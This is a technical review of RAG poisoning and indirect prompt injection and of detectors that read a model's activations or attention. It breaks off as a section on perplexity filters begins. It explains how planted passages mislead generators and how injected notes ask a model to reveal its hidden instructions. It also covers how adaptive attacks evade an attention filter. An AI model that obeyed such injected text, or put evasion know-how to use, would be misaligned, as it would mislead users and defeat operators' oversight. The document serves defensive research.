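# Detecting poisoned retrieval and injected context from a language model's activations, and the limits of detectors that rely on one signal

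## How retrieved text can mislead a model, and what a detector can measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write its answer. This lets the model use facts that are newer than its training data, or private to one organisation, without retraining. It also lets anyone who can write to the document store influence the answer. An attacker may plant a false statement for the model to repeat, or hide an instruction for it to follow. Researchers have built many detectors for such text. Some examine the documents or the search results. Others measure the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the documents, before it starts writing the answer.

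### One question through a RAG system

A RAG system has a store of documents, a retriever that searches it, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, uses the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" as its example.

Part of the work happens before anyone asks anything. An encoder, which is a small neural network, converts every passage *p* in the store into an embedding: a vector of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. When the question *q* arrives, an encoder converts it in the same way, and the retriever computes a similarity score for each passage:

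score(*p*) = sim(E_q(*q*), E_p(*p*))

Here E_q and E_p are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same network), and sim is usually the dot product or cosine similarity of the two vectors. The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the top *k*. Tan and colleagues set *k* to five, a common choice. The system then inserts the five passages and the question into a fixed prompt template, with instructions to answer briefly from the context or reply "I don't know" if the context doesn't contain the answer. With ordinary passages in the store, the generator answers "Everest".

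Suppose an attacker has added passages stating that Fuji is the highest mountain. If they rank among the top five, the generator's prompt contains them along with an instruction to rely on the retrieved text, and it answers "Fuji". Every component has worked as designed. The retriever returned passages on the right subject, since similarity measures subject and not truth, and the generator answered from its context as instructed. The attacker changed neither the user's question nor the model's weights.

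### Why planted text must both rank highly and persuade

A planted passage has to clear two hurdles, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, state as necessary conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks in the top *k* for the question the attacker has in mind. The generation condition is that the generator, with that passage as its context, produces the attacker's answer. They measure success over *M* target questions as the fraction for which both hold:

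success rate = (1/*M*) · Σ 1[LLM(*Q*ᵢ, top-*k*(*Q*ᵢ, *D* ∪ *G*)) = *R*ᵢ]

*D* is the original store, *G* is the set of planted texts, *Q*ᵢ is a target question, and *R*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

With five planted texts per question, in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, even though the attacker could neither read the store nor query the generator. Weaker attacks that Zou and colleagues tested show that it matters both whether the retriever fetches the planted texts and whether those texts assert a false answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, texts that were always retrieved but asserted no false answer changed only 3% of the answers. False statements that weren't tailored to the retriever filled about half of the five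 retrieval slots and succeeded on 69% of questions, compared with 97% for the full attack. On HotpotQA, another question set, such statements filled nearly every slot and succeeded on all the questions, so being on the right subject can be enough to get a text retrieved.

Zou and colleagues measured their headline success rate in a setting that favours the attacker. They planted five texts and retrieved five, so poisoned text filled almost the whole context, and they chose questions with short factual answers. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, cite later attacks that reach 86 to 98% success with a single planted document. They also reran the original poisoned texts for Natural Questions with a different retriever and a set of Claude, Mistral and Llama models, and measured 79% success with no defence. They attribute the drop from 97% to the change of retriever and models.

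### False facts and hidden instructions

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false documents so that the generator gives the answer the attacker wants. The model still performs the user's task, but from bad evidence. The attack takes no technical skill. Futurism reported that a journalist, Germain, published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their talent for eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Fraudsters use the same method. Gizmodo described a report by the security company Aurascape on fake customer-service numbers that appeared in answers from Perplexity and Google AI Overviews. The method does not always work. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, covered an experiment in which researchers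 posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools picked up one invented concept within a week, but most of the other topics did not get through.

In indirect prompt injection, the retrieved text instead contains an instruction that the attacker wants the model to follow in place of the user's request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support ticket with a note addressed to the AI system that processes it. The user has asked for a summary, but the note contains a request for the model to reveal its hidden instructions. Such a note can work because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of webpages, emails and tool results as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole sequence passes through the same computation, with no hard boundary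 between instructions and data. If the model is an agent that can send messages or run code, following the note can leak data or alter files as well as produce a wrong answer.

A model can also process an injected instruction without following it. Exposure means the model has processed the injected text, and breach means the model has acted on it.

Injected commands are easier to notice than poisoned facts. A command addressed to a machine is out of place in an encyclopedia article about mountains, but a false sentence about a mountain's height has the same form as a true one. Zou and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their own poisoning attack, calling injected instructions less stealthy. Developers have also had more success training models to resist commands. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful injection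 against its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version. That training does not easily carry over to false facts, because a RAG system is meant to make the model use what the documents state.

Poisoning and injection can occur together. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies poisoning as an attack on the store before retrieval and injection as an attack on the assembled context after it, but several of the attacks it reviews plant documents that contain commands. An input that combines kinds of manipulation, such as a false fact and an instruction, is a hybrid input.

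### Activations, attention and probes

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called its activation at that layer. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. By the upper layers, the vector for the word "mountain" reflects the surrounding passage as well as the word itself.

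Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the head draws information from each token in proportion to its weight. In the mountain example, the weights from the last token of the prompt to the Fuji passages give a rough measure of how much the answer will draw on them.

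Earlier research, which Gupta and Tembey review, found that properties such as truthfulness, harmfulness and the tendency to refuse correspond to directions in the space of activations. If the presence of poisoned or injected text also has a direction of its own, a very simple classifier can find it. Such a classifier is a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard form of the linear probe. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ at one chosen layer, the score is

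*f* = (1/*n*) · Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ

where *w* is a vector of learned weights. The probe adds a learned constant, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. Training adjusts *w* and the constant on labelled examples and leaves the language model untouched. Running the probe costs almost nothing extra, because the model computes the activations anyway.

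The average in that formula dilutes the effect of a short planted passage. If a planted sentence takes up 20 of a prompt's 2,000 tokens, its effect on the average is one hundredth of its effect on its own tokens. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and they got better results by using the highest-scoring token instead of an average. Tan and colleagues read only the last token of the prompt, at every layer, and treat it as a summary of everything before it.

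### Where a detector can measure

Between the arrival of a document in the store and the delivery of an answer, a defender has four places to take measurements.

| Place | What a detector measures | In the mountain example | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document text | Fluency, wording, phrases that resemble commands | Does the Fuji passage read like ordinary prose? | The document store |
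| Retrieval statistics | Similarity scores, resemblance among the retrieved passages | Do the Fuji passages match the question more closely than encyclopedia text usually does? | The retriever |
| Generator's internal state | Activations and attention | Do the activations resemble those from known poisoned answers? | The running model |
| Output | The answer | Do other models, or other documents, give a different answer? | The answer itself |

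A single-signal detector bases its decision on one kind of measurement, such as fluency or activations. Where a detector takes its measurement also determines when it can act. A check on document text can run once, when the document enters the store, and a probe on the prompt can stop the model before it writes anything. As Gupta and Tembey point out, a detector that needs the model's answer cannot block generation before it begins, which matters most when the model is about to use a tool.

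Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A classifier learns to separate labelled attacks from harmless examples. If the labels mark exposure, it learns to recognise that an injection is present; if they mark breach, it learns to recognise that the model obeyed one. An outlier detector trains only on normal data and flags anything sufficiently far from it. One of the simplest probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) shows how the two are related. It scores a new text by its similarity to the average activation of the positive examples minus its similarity to the average activation of the negative ones. Without the positive average, it is a basic outlier detector.

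A classifier may miss an attack unlike those in its training data. An outlier detector needs no attack examples, but it depends on the poison being anomalous context, meaning text that makes the model's internal state or the retrieval statistics differ from what ordinary text produces. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 papers and regard this dependence as a widespread weakness, because many defences assume that poison stands out, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the store. An outlier detector may also flag harmless but unusual documents.

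A defender often has only a few attack examples and a lot of normal traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation on two other tasks, detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each. The advantage almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. Poisoned documents may be harder to learn than spam, which they call a relatively simple concept for current models.

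Reading activations or attention requires access to the model's internal computation, known as white-box access. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has this access, as does the developer of a closed model. A customer who only receives text from a closed model through an API does not. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that model providers run the detector for their users. Providers already run probes at scale for another purpose, catching users who seek dangerous help. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic, as part of a system that adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

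### Error rates and the rarity of attacks

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Definitions of an attack vary. Tan and colleagues count a response as poisoned only if the planted text changed the answer, so their true positive rate leaves out planted documents that had no effect. Lowering the threshold τ raises both rates, so one pair of rates describes a detector at only one threshold.

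Researchers compare detectors across all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. One detector could rank 90% of attacks above every harmless case and scatter the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Another could rank every attack above 95% of harmless cases but below the other 5%, perhaps because those contain harmless text formatted like an attack. Both would have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first would catch about 90% of attacks and the second would catch none.

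Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is real, which depends on how common attacks are. In the headline result of *RevPRAG*, the detector has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of about 1%. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is poisoned. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are poisoned, and the detector catches 98 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 clean answers, which is 999. Of its 1,097 alarms, 98 are real, or about 9%. In general, for a share π of poisoned answers,

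share of alarms that are real = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. On a test set that is half poisoned and half clean, like the one Tan and colleagues built, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim also test on an even split. The practice is reasonable for measuring the two rates, but the proportion of correct alarms on such a set does not carry over to real traffic. For half the alarms to be real at one poisoned answer in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

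The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. If the system withholds the answer, 999 users in the example lose a good answer so that 98 avoid a bad one. Anthropic's system instead sends exchanges its probe flags to a classifier that uses more compute, so more false alarms from the probe are acceptable. Over one month of traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. That rate is for a system that screens for dangerous requests, not poisoned documents, but a detector of poisoned answers with the same false positive rate and a 98% true positive rate would raise 50 false alarms in the example instead of 999, and about two in three of its alarms would be real. A second check reduces false alarms this much only if it clears most of the harmless cases that the first one flags, which it won't do if the same unusual but harmless documents trigger both.

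## Benchmark tests of detectors that read the generator's activations and attention

Three published detectors use the generator's internal state to detect knowledge poisoning. RevPRAG uses activations, while the Attention-Variance Filter and D-SCAN use attention, as Attention Tracker does to detect hidden instructions. All three poisoning detectors performed well in their developers' experiments, but those experiments defined a poisoned case in different ways. In the D-SCAN paper's re-test, RevPRAG performed far below its published figures.

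### How RevPRAG classifies an answer

RevPRAG is based on the hypothesis that a model's activations just before it answers differ depending on whether it is about to give a planted answer or a correct one. Tan and colleagues first checked this visually. They averaged the activations of Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B over all layers and projected them into two dimensions, where the two kinds of answer fell largely into separate clusters.

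RevPRAG takes the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, this gives a grid of about 131,000 numbers. Unlike a linear probe on a single layer, the detector can use how the activation changes from layer to layer.

Next comes normalisation. For the activations in the dataset, the detector computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and rescales each activation:

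normalised activation = (activation − μ) / σ

This stops numbers that are always large from dominating the rest. A ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network that researchers designed for recognising images, then converts the grid into an embedding. Its training uses triplets of examples: an anchor *x*ₐ, a positive *x*ₚ from the same class as the anchor, and a negative *x*ₙ from the other class. The same network processes all three, and training reduces the loss

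*L* = max(Dist(*x*ₐ, *x*ₚ) − Dist(*x*ₐ, *x*ₙ) + margin, 0)

where Dist is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose that the margin is 1, the positive lies 2 units from the anchor, and the negative lies 2.5 units away. The loss is 0.5, and training pushes the negative outwards. Once the negative is at least 3 units away, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Over many triplets, poisoned cases gather near one another and away from clean ones.

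RevPRAG classifies a new case by computing its embedding and assigning it the label of the nearest example in a labelled support set. The support set contains 100 examples by default, and sizes from 50 to 250 gave similar results. Classification takes about two milliseconds and can run before the model answers.

### RevPRAG's published results

Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (a collection of real search queries). Half the questions in each were clean and half were poisoned. GPT-4 wrote the correct and false answers. They used 70% of the cases for training, 20% for testing and 10% for the support set, and ran the experiment on five models: GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

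| Question set | True positive rate, lowest to highest of five models | False positive rate, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 98.2–99.4% | 0.6–1.9% |
| HotpotQA | 97.0–98.5% | 1.6–7.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 97.8–99.9% | 0.1–2.5% |

Further tests on HotpotQA, with three of the models, changed one part of the set-up at a time. Across four retrievers, the true positive rate stayed between 96.6% and 99.9%, while the false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.5%. Across three methods of writing the poisoned text, the true positive rate ranged from 96.1% to 98.6%. The detector worked about as well when one of the five retrieved texts was planted as when all five were. Spelling and grammar mistakes in half of the clean documents had little effect, as did switching to open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last.

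The false positive rates vary much more than the true positive rates. With Llama2-13B on HotpotQA, RevPRAG flagged 97.0% of the poisoned answers and 7.0% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 1.4% of the flagged answers would be poisoned, compared with 9% at the headline rates.

Tan and colleagues' comparison with a RoBERTa text classifier raises a doubt about how much the activations contribute. The classifier is a small language model that classifies the retrieved documents without access to the generator. On HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, it caught 95.6% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1.8%, while RevPRAG caught 97.3% with a rate of 1.7%. This suggests that most of the poisoned text in that benchmark was recognisable from its wording. RevPRAG's advantage was larger on the other two question sets, where its false positive rate was about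 1% and the text classifier's was 6% to 7%.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) offer a possible reason in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, which surveys 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and examines how each set of poisoned texts was made. The released code for Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack puts the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage. Ordinary documents almost never contain the user's exact question, so a detector can score well by recognising the repetition. Tan and colleagues generated most of their poison by following PoisonedRAG, but Kumar and Sahaym found no code for RevPRAG and could not determine whether its test passages contained the question.

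The training and test cases also came from the same collections. Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the detector when new attacks appear, and they report no test in which it was trained on one attack or question set and tested on another. They also did not test it against adaptive attacks, which attackers change in response to the detector. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that publishing the code could lead to such attacks, and suggest adding more internal and external information to the detector if that happens.

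### What RevPRAG's labels leave out

RevPRAG's two classes of RAG answers differ both in whether the context is poisoned and in whether the answer is correct.

| | Model gives the correct answer | Model gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | Labelled clean | Left out |
| Poisoned documents | Left out | Labelled poisoned, if it is the attacker's answer |

Tan and colleagues left out failed attacks, in which the model answers correctly despite the planted text, because they regard a malicious answer as more harmful than a malicious input. A defender may still want to know about failed attacks, since the same document could succeed with the next user or after a model update.

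Failed attacks are common when little of the context is poisoned. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted PoisonedRAG passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the responses, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about 9. Some responses mentioned the false answer to question or reject it. The scoring rule therefore strongly affects how many attacks count as successful, and so which cases a detector like RevPRAG is trained to label as poisoned.

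The benchmark also has no wrong answers from clean documents, which occur when the retriever misses the right passage or the model misreads it. Because every clean case had a correct answer, the published false positive rate does not measure how often RevPRAG flags these errors. A detector that had only learned to recognise wrong answers would have scored just as well. Flagging wrong answers might be useful, but the flags would not be evidence of an attack, and an investigator who followed them up would search the document store for poisoned text that was not there.

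The two classes also differ superficially, in answer length. GPT2-XL's correct answers on Natural Questions averaged 12 words and its poisoned answers 7, with similar gaps on the other two question sets. The activation at the end of the prompt shapes the answer that follows, so it may carry some information about the answer's length or form. Tan and colleagues did not match the two classes on length, so their results cannot rule out that this information is part of the signal.

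### How the Attention-Variance Filter works

The Attention-Variance Filter looks for individual poisoned passages instead of classifying the whole answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason in *Through the Stealth Lens* that if one poisoned passage among ten determines the answer, the model must have relied on it far more than on the other nine. They use attention as a rough measure of that reliance and state that it does not prove a passage caused the answer.

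The filter first needs an answer from the model. For each token *i* of the answer and each token *j* of the input, it averages the attention weight over all heads and layers to get a single number *A*[*i*, *j*]. It then adds up these numbers for each passage *z*:

score(*z*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*[*i*, *j*]

The inner sum runs over the α tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and a version that includes every token. Each passage's share of the attention is its score divided by the total for all passages, as a percentage.

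The variance of the passages' attention shares is high when one passage receives much more attention than the others. If the variance exceeds a threshold δ, the filter removes the passage with the largest share, recomputes attention for the remaining passages, and repeats. It stops when the variance falls to δ or when it reaches the operator's limit on removals. Before filtering, it sorts the passages by attention, because models tend to give extra attention to text closest to the answer.

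Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold δ at 26.2, one standard deviation above the average variance for clean passages with one question set and one model. If nine of ten passages received equal attention, the tenth would have to receive about 25% of the total to exceed δ.

The method depends on poisoned passages being in the minority. If most passages support the false answer, the attention spreads over them and the variance falls. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half the passages are poisoned and that at least two clean passages support the correct answer. They argue that an attacker can rarely supply most of the results of a search over a large collection. The main experiment in *PoisonedRAG* violated this assumption because five planted texts filled almost all of the five retrieval slots.

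### How the filter performed

The main tests used ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned, and allowed the filter to remove one passage. They covered five models, including GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues computed the attention with Mistral-7B instead. The filter still reduced the success rate of an instruction attack on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, from 33% to between 5% and 7%. A defender without access to the deployed model may be able to use another model's attention.

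The averages below are for the version of the filter that counts every token. The attack columns cover PoisonedRAG and an attack that inserts an instruction to give a specific answer.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with filter | Accuracy without attack, no defence | Accuracy without attack, with filter | Clean sets that lost a passage (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
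| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 24% | 8% | 61% | 58% | 10% |
| RealtimeQA | 33% | 7% | 66% | 61% | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 22% | 7% | 60% | 56% | 36% |

Choudhary and colleagues report slightly lower average attack success rates, between 4.8% and 6.6%. Those averages match the best of the three settings of α for each combination of model, question set and attack, but a defender could not know the best setting in advance. The difference is small here but much larger in a further test with Wikipedia passages. In that test, the instruction attack succeeded on 90% of HotpotQA questions with an undefended Llama 2. The filter reduced this to 10% when it counted the top ten tokens in each passage, but only to 44% when it counted all of them.

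A false positive in the table means that the filter removed a passage from a clean set. The average rate is 24%, which would be too high for a detector that withholds answers. This filter discards only one passage in ten, and the other nine usually contain the answer too, so accuracy falls by about four percentage points. But because about a quarter of clean questions trigger a removal, a removal is very weak evidence that someone has attacked the store.

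Choudhary and colleagues tested the attention signal more directly by taking attacks that had worked on an undefended system and comparing each poisoned set of passages with the clean set for the same question. The poisoned set had the higher attention variance 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate measurement with two models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the cases where the attack had worked without the filter. Results varied widely around both averages. For PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1, counting five tokens per passage, the poisoned set had the higher variance only 41% of the time.

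Part of the signal may come from passage length. To simulate a strong attacker, the researchers repeated the PoisonedRAG text twice in each planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym list this repetition as a cue that can stand in for the repeated question. It made the passages about twice as long as clean ones (370 to 390 characters, compared with about 190). For these texts, counting every token identified the poisoned set better than counting only the top five in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. For the instruction attack, whose passages were at most slightly longer than clean ones, counting every token did worse in 9 of 12. One would expect this pattern if long passages accumulate attention because they are long. Length cannot fully explain the signal, however, because the filter also worked well against the short instruction passages.

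Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the retrieved passages, and used two automated methods to adapt the poisoned text to the filter. Across two models and three question sets, the adapted attacks succeeded on 10% to 35% of questions, averaging 22%. Each rate in that range comes from only 20 questions, so the highest is 7 successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. The researchers also favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked without a defence, so the 22% is not directly comparable with the 7% or 8% in the table.

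The paper describes these attacks as an extreme limit rather than a practical threat, because adapting a passage to one question took up to five hours on a high-end processor. That much computing time would deter someone who wants to corrupt thousands of answers, but it would matter less to an attacker with one valuable target, such as a bank's customer-service number. The attacker must also know the model and the exact clean passages, which is a greater obstacle, at least where the store is private.

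### How D-SCAN measures concentrated attention

D-SCAN, by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, uses the same observation to classify a whole answer as attacked or clean. It starts from the density of attention on each document. For a document *D*ₖ with *L*ₖ tokens, the density is

Attn(*D*ₖ) = (1/*L*ₖ) · Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

where αₜⱼ is the attention from token *t* of the answer to token *j* of the document. Dividing by the length prevents a long document from scoring highly just because it has more tokens. D-SCAN then divides each density by the total for all the documents, which gives weights *w*ₖ that sum to one, and computes their entropy:

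*H* = −Σₖ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ

Entropy is highest when attention is evenly spread. With five documents of equal weight, each *w*ₖ is 0.2, and *H* = −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61. If one document has a weight of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, *H* = −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy in poisoned cases and call the effect attention collapse.

D-SCAN combines the entropy with other measures, including the variance and density of attention, computed over both documents and individual tokens. A linear classifier makes the decision by adding up the measures with learned weights. Like the Attention-Variance Filter, D-SCAN needs the model's answer before it can compute anything.

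Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, three sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. Each clean case had five Wikipedia documents, and in each poisoned case PoisonedRAG texts replaced two of the five. The model answered every question ten times. Using all ten answers, D-SCAN reached an AUROC of 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue. With a single answer per question, as in ordinary use, the scores fell to 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88.

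The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it gives no false positive rate at a working threshold. Its best F1 score is 0.86, on 2Wiki. A detector that caught 86% of attacks and flagged 14% of clean cases would get that score on a balanced test, though other pairs of rates would produce it too. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than one in 100 of that detector's alarms would be correct.

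Ren and colleagues regard concentration on particular documents as the dominant signal, and they tested this by removing groups of measures. On 2Wiki, removing the document-level measures reduced the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.81, and removing the token-level ones reduced it to 0.86. On MuSiQue the two losses were almost equal. On HotpotQA, removing the token-level measures lowered the AUROC more, to 0.75, compared with 0.80 without the document-level ones. These results support using both kinds of measure better than they support treating one as dominant.

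### Why poisoned answers are more confident

Many methods for detecting false answers look for uncertainty, assuming that a model is less confident when it makes something up. Ren and colleagues tested this assumption on poisoned answers and found that the model gave the tokens it wrote a higher average probability in poisoned answers than in clean ones. When the model answered the same question ten times, the poisoned answers also resembled one another more closely than the clean ones did. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore tend to rank poisoned answers as safer than clean ones.

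The choice of questions may explain much of this, as well as the concentration of attention. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors was born first. With clean documents, the model has to find two names and two dates in different places, and the retriever may have missed one of them, so the model's attention spreads out and its answer is tentative. A planted document states the answer outright, so the model can copy it with confidence and needs little from the other four documents.

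A harmless question that a single document answers could produce the same pattern. If a user asks when a treaty took effect and one of the five documents gives the date, the model should concentrate on that document. The entropy could easily be 0.78, as in the example above, and the formula doesn't measure whether the dominant document is true. Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN only on questions that need several documents, so its false positive rate on simple factual questions is unknown.

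Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that when very few clean passages contain the correct answer, those passages may attract high attention and be removed by the Attention-Variance Filter. Partly for this reason, they assume that at least two clean passages support the answer. Private document collections often violate this assumption. For example, a company's refund policy may appear in only one document. The reported false positive rates do not show how common this problem is, because Choudhary and colleagues did not sort the clean questions by the number of passages that held the answer.

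Another weakness of D-SCAN's benchmark is that its poisoned documents tend to be longer than its clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym found that in the released data, clean documents were always 100 words long, while poisoned ones mostly ran from 119 to 162 words. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's on any of the question sets. D-SCAN evidently does not make full use of length, and its density formula corrects for length in part. But the number of tokens in a document also affects how attention spreads over them, so some information about length could still reach the classifier through the token-level measures. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector is picking up anything deeper than length. Ren and colleagues also report no test against adaptive attacks.

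### The re-test of RevPRAG

Ren and colleagues compared D-SCAN with several other methods on the same data. These included ReDeEP and HaloScope, which detect hallucinations, the false statements that models produce without any attack. In two further comparisons, the detector was a language model with no special training.

| Method (AUROC) | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
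| Qwen2.5-7B as the detector | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as the detector | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In tests by Ren and colleagues, RevPRAG did worse than an untrained 7-billion-parameter model on all three question sets. It also did worse than in its original test, and the change of metric does not explain the drop. In the original test on HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, RevPRAG flagged 97.3% of poisoned cases and correctly passed 98.3% of clean ones. Given one poisoned and one clean case chosen at random, it would therefore classify both correctly 0.973 × 0.983 = 95.6% of the time, and whenever it did, it would rank the poisoned case higher. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.956, but Ren and colleagues measured 0.71.

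Differences in models and questions are a weak explanation for the two papers' different results. Both papers use HotpotQA, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Ren and colleagues analysed, is closely related to the Llama3-8B in the original test. The amount of poison does not explain much either, because Tan and colleagues measured true positive rates of at least 97% and false positive rates below 5% with two planted texts, the same number as in the re-test.

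The definition of a positive case differs more. Ren and colleagues counted every case with planted documents as poisoned, whether or not the attack worked, so their test measures exposure, whereas RevPRAG's design targets answers that the poison has changed. Suppose that RevPRAG ranks every successful attack above every clean case but is no better than chance on failed ones. If a share *s* of attacks fails, its AUROC is

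(1 − *s*) · 1 + *s* · 0.5 = 1 − *s*/2

About half the attacks would have to fail to bring this down to between 0.71 and 0.75. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, 40% of responses lacked the attacker's answer when one passage was poisoned, and 4% lacked it when five were. The failure rate with two poisoned passages is probably between these, so failed attacks could explain a good part of the drop but perhaps not all of it. The share of failures would be higher under the stricter test of whether the model endorsed the answer.

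The clean cases also differ. The original benchmark included only clean cases with correct answers. The re-test used whatever clean documents the retriever returned for difficult questions, and there is no sign that it excluded wrong answers. The published scores suggest this may matter. RevPRAG outputs a yes-or-no label rather than a graded score, and the AUROC of such a label is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If Ren and colleagues calculated AUROC this way, their AUROC and F1 figures together imply that RevPRAG caught 89% to 93% of the poisoned cases and flagged 42% to 46% of the clean ones. Most of the loss would then come from false alarms on clean documents, not from failed attacks. This calculation does not apply if they derived a graded score from the distances between embeddings.

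Ren and colleagues' test may understate RevPRAG's performance, because they were comparing it with their own method, and researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than its competitors. RevPRAG also has many settings that affect its training, and Kumar and Sahaym found no public code for it, so anyone who re-tests it probably has to rebuild it from the description. An imperfect copy might explain a modest shortfall, but it is less likely to explain a fall from 0.96 to 0.71, unless the method is so sensitive to its settings that other users would have the same difficulty.

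RevPRAG's original score may also have been too high. Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned documents in the re-test almost never contained the target question. If the passages that Tan and colleagues used did contain it, RevPRAG may have learned to respond to the repeated question. The RoBERTa text classifier also did well on the original HotpotQA data, which is consistent with this explanation.

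These explanations lead to different predictions. If failed attacks are responsible, RevPRAG's performance should recover on a test that includes only successful attacks. If the clean cases are responsible, its false alarms should cluster on questions that the model got wrong without poison. If RevPRAG relied on the planted text repeating the question, it should do poorly on both successful and failed attacks whenever the text doesn't repeat it.

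## Benchmark tests of detectors that read the retrieval stage

A detector can also run before the generator processes anything, using information from the search. It can use each passage's text, embedding and similarity to the question, as well as how often the retriever returns the passage over many questions. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the question and a passage together, and the detector can use its activations too. None of these measurements shows whether a passage will change the answer, but they don't require white-box access to the generator. An organisation that rents its generator through an API can therefore take them if it runs its own retriever, as is often the case.

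### Text fluency

The oldest of these signals is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of *t* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold.

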